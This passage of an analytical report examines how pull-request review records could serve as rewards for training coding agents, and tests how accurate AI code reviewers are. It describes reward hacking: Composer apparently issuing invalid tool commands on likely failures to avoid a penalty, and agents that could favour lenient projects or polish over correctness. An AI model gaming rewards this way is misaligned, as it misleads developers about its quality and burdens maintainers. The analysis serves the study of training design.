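Errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones, because the model can learn the pattern. Excluding the silent cases, 74% of Codex's rejections were agent failures, compared with 35% of Devin's. A penalty for rejection would therefore reflect an agent failure more often for Codex than for Devin. Merge rates also vary widely between repositories, so an agent could raise its reward without writing better code by sending more work to lenient projects.

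Wei and colleagues' method avoids this problem because it compares 16 attempts at the same task, all scored against the same patch. A real pull request usually records one attempt, so training on merges requires comparing changes from different projects and maintainers.

Peralta and colleagues suggest dropping the silent rejections when evaluating agents, but this is less cautious than it looks. The 53.4% holds for all rejections only if the silent ones were failures as often as the explained ones. If none of the silent ones were failures, the true share is 35.7%, and if all were, it is 68.8%.

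Removing unexplained rejections also changes how much of each agent's work remains. Nakashima and colleagues read the same number of rejections for each agent, but removing the unexplained ones would leave about 19 for Codex and 55 for Devin. A model trained on the rest would learn much more from Devin's mistakes than from Codex's.

The damage is greater if a developer drops silent rejections but keeps silent merges. *Merged, Not Measured* found 111 performance fixes by Copilot that projects merged or closed without any human text. Projects merged 41 (37%), so removing the 70 rejections would leave only successful fixes. The merged and rejected fixes had similar descriptions and sizes, but the merged ones came from repositories that had accepted 77% of earlier agent pull requests, compared with 45% for the rejected ones. Dropping the rejections would therefore remove more cases from stricter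 projects.

An agent can also learn to produce the kinds of cases that are discarded from training. Cursor originally left out examples in which Composer issued an invalid tool command. Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid the penalty. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures. If maintainers tend to close huge, confusing pull requests without comment, leaving out silent rejections could similarly teach an agent that such pull requests carry no penalty.

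It would be better to keep silent rejections as a separate category and ask maintainers about a random sample of them. Their answers would give an estimated failure rate for each agent or type of project, which training could use in place of a flat 0.

### When approval comes too easily

The labels on merged work can also be wrong, because reviewers merge some flawed changes. In the projects that merge 80% of sound changes and 40% of flawed ones, avoiding a flaw raises the chance of a merge by 40 percentage points. If a polished description adds 10 points, avoiding a flaw has four times the effect of polish. But if reviewers read less closely and merge 75% of flawed changes, avoiding a flaw adds only 5 points, half the effect of polish. Training would then put more weight on looking acceptable than on being correct.

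The average reward would also rise, from 0.6 to 0.775 if half the changes are flawed, even though the code is the same. A company watching that number would think its agent had improved. If habituation caused the rise in approval that Yu and colleagues found among repeat reviewers, that rise would inflate a reward in the same way.

Such measures can change even when the model stays the same. When Microsoft stopped the editor from showing ignored Copilot inline suggestions again, without changing the model, dismissals per user fell by 22.4%. Introducing the new unified model along with other editor changes reduced dismissals by only 10.1%, which wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) also found that personal coding habits and the project help to distinguish accepted suggestions from rejected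 ones.

A developer training an agent could compare each reviewer's verdict with that person's usual approval rate. This would correct for stable differences between strict and lenient reviewers. It wouldn't help much with a reviewer who becomes more lenient over time, because a rising approval rate could also mean that the code has improved.

Jackson and colleagues argue that real users are hard to fool because they are trying to get work done. This is persuasive for faults that users notice quickly, but less so for a security hole or a duplicated function that causes trouble a year later, after the model has received its reward.

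Weak approval can also affect training that only imitates merged code. Wei and colleagues' data end in August 2024, before coding agents opened many pull requests. A newer collection would include agent code that people merged within minutes. Wei and colleagues' bot filter, which searched titles, descriptions and usernames for words such as "dependabot", would miss most Codex work because it comes from the user's own account. New models could then learn older models' mistakes from code that nobody had read.

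### Remedies and what they would cost maintainers

Several changes could make review records more informative. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether any of them improves agents, so the case for each rests on what is known about the records.

**A required reason for closing.** GitHub could require maintainers to choose a reason from a short list when they close a pull request, such as "doesn't work", "duplicate" or "not wanted". It already lets people mark comments by Copilot's reviewer as "Addressed", "Won't fix" or "Incorrect", though giving a reason is optional (GitHub, 2026).

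Projects closed about 7,300 pull requests in AIDev's detailed subset without merging them. Choosing a reason for each one, at ten seconds apiece, would have taken about 20 hours, spread over 2,807 repositories. Projects that receive a lot of low-quality agent work would spend most of that time. Tired maintainers might also pick the first option every time, which would replace missing labels with false ones. Including a "prefer not to say" option would make the other answers more trustworthy.

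Training could give more weight to a merge if a second person had reviewed it or left inline comments. This would require no extra work from maintainers, but the records are weak evidence of how carefully anyone read the code. Russo estimates that differences between repositories account for 77% of the variation in whether an agent's pull request receives any review or comment, so the weights would mostly favour certain projects. They could also reward an agent for leaving small, obvious mistakes that attract comments. Recording which files reviewers open, and for how long, would be a better measure, but many people would reasonably object to being monitored.

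**Separating steering from evaluation.** A critic should learn from comments that identify faults in the code, not from comments that steer the agent. Text patterns like those Duma and colleagues used can do much of the sorting without adding work for reviewers. They are less reliable for comments that do both, such as an instruction to handle a particular missing case. Asking reviewers to label those would add a click to each comment.

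**Delayed rewards.** A developer could reduce the reward for a merge if the project later reverted the change or had to fix it. This also takes maintainers almost no work, and it would catch some faults that reviewers missed. But such events are rare. The dotnet/runtime team reverted 0.6% of Copilot's merged pull requests, so 1,000 merges would provide about six examples. Each reward would also have to wait until 30 to 90 days after the merge, which is a problem when the model changes every few hours.

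A project could estimate how many defects its reviewers miss by picking a few merged changes at random and asking another person to review the version that the first reviewer saw, without showing them the first review. Suppose the first reviewers found 12 defects in these changes, the second reviewers found 10, and 6 were the same. The second group found half of the first group's defects. If the two groups work independently and every defect is equally easy to find, the second group also found about half of all the defects, so there were about 20. Together the groups found 16, so both missed about 4. The true number missed is probably higher, since both groups are likely to miss subtle defects.

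Reviewing a sample of merged pull requests a second time is the most expensive of these remedies. The repositories in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* merged 9,697 pull requests with an AI mark in June 2026. Reviewing 5% of them again, at half an hour each, would take about 240 hours a month. But only this remedy directly measures what reviewers miss, so it could show whether a rising merge rate reflects better code or weaker scrutiny. The companies that train the agents would benefit most and could pay for it, as METR paid the maintainers in its study.

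### Consent and the use of reviewers' work

Reviewers write comments to improve a project, and most of them probably don't expect their comments to be used to train a commercial product. Anyone can read and collect comments on public pull requests, as Wei and colleagues did. But reviewers may not agree to the use of their comments for training, even when access to them is legal.

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced that from 24 April the company would train models on data from users of Copilot's Free, Pro and Pro+ plans unless they opted out. It excluded Business and Enterprise users. A longer notice from GitHub lists what the company may collect, including suggestions that people accept or modify, surrounding code, and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. GitHub says that training on earlier data from Microsoft employees raised acceptance rates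 in several programming languages, but gives no figures.

The notice excludes the stored content of issues, discussions and private repositories. Pull request reviews are in neither list, so reviewers can't easily tell whether the policy covers their comments. The choice to opt out also belongs to the Copilot user. If a volunteer maintainer gives that user's agent ten comments and the user pastes them into a Copilot chat, the maintainer has no obvious way to refuse.

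Written rules raise fewer of these problems because they can stay inside the project. GitHub says Copilot uses its memories about a repository only in that repository, and only contributors with write permission can cause the agent to create them. Cursor's code-review product, Bugbot, learns rules from reactions, replies and human comments. According to Zhao's *Bugbot now self-improves with learned rules*, users can edit or delete these rules. Removing one person's comments from a trained model would be much harder.

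### Whether AI reviewers could fill the gap

AI reviewers can comment on every attempt at very little cost. If they were accurate, training would need far fewer human reviews. In November 2026, Shen, Zhang and Wang tested the accuracy of AI reviewers on patches that look right but may be wrong (*How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*).

The researchers took 90 patches that agents had written for Django, a Python web framework. All of them had passed the original tests in SWE-benchVerified. The researchers classed 55 as wrong and 35 as correct, using stricter tests and their own checks. Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 each reviewed every patch at three effort settings, which control how much work the model does before answering. The models could read the project's code and run tests.

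| Reviewer | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Difference in average reward | Cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus, high effort | 45% | 6% | 0.49 | $0.120 |
| Opus, medium effort | 47% | 6% | 0.47 | $0.095 |
| Sonnet, high effort | 49% | 9% | 0.42 | $0.047 |
| Haiku, high effort | 51% | 11% | 0.38 | $0.008 |
| Haiku, low effort | 78% | 6% | 0.16 | $0.002 |

The fourth column shows how much more reward a correct patch would receive than a wrong one, on average, if each acceptance were worth 1 and each rejection 0. Perfect reviews would give a difference of 1. Opus at high effort gives about 0.5, so its verdicts carry useful information, but an agent that produced wrong patches of this kind would still receive a reward for almost half of them.

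Repeating the reviews probably wouldn't help much. Opus gave the same verdict all 20 times that the researchers repeated a high-effort review. Consistent errors are a particular problem in reinforcement learning, because an agent that finds one can exploit it repeatedly. Combining different models helps somewhat. Opus at medium effort rejected 29 of the 55 wrong patches and Haiku at high effort rejected 27, but 22 of those were the same, so together they caught 34.

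Some of the accepted patches may not be wrong. The stricter tests are based on the official fix and sometimes check behaviour that the issue never asked for. A language model judged that the issue required the tested behaviour for only 6 of the 55 patches counted as wrong, did not require it for 32, and was unclear for 14. Opus at high effort accepted only one of the six, which is encouraging, but six patches are far too few to show how well it catches clear mistakes.

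The reviewers' written feedback was more informative than their verdicts. Across all settings, they accepted a wrong patch 290 times but still described the defect in 111 of those reviews. When they rejected a wrong patch, they named the tested defect in 146 of 205 cases. A developer could therefore gain more by using an AI reviewer's comments as critique data, with a person or a test checking which are right, than by using its verdicts as a reward.

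Familiarity with the project may make Opus's verdicts worse. Given only the issue text, Opus reproduced about two thirds of the changed lines in the official fixes, not counting lines already in the issue. This suggests that it had seen many of the fixes in training. At high effort, it accepted 57% of the wrong patches for issues whose fix it could fully reproduce, and 31% of the wrong patches for other issues. Harder issues could explain this difference, but Opus may also have approved patches because they resembled the fix it remembered. Its accuracy could therefore differ on new code from a private project.

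An AI reviewer that never missed a bug could read the 117 pull requests in Peralta and colleagues' sample that were rejected without explanation and report which changes worked. But it couldn't tell whether a maintainer had already chosen another fix, dropped the feature, or opened the pull request only to try out the agent, unless somebody had written that down.
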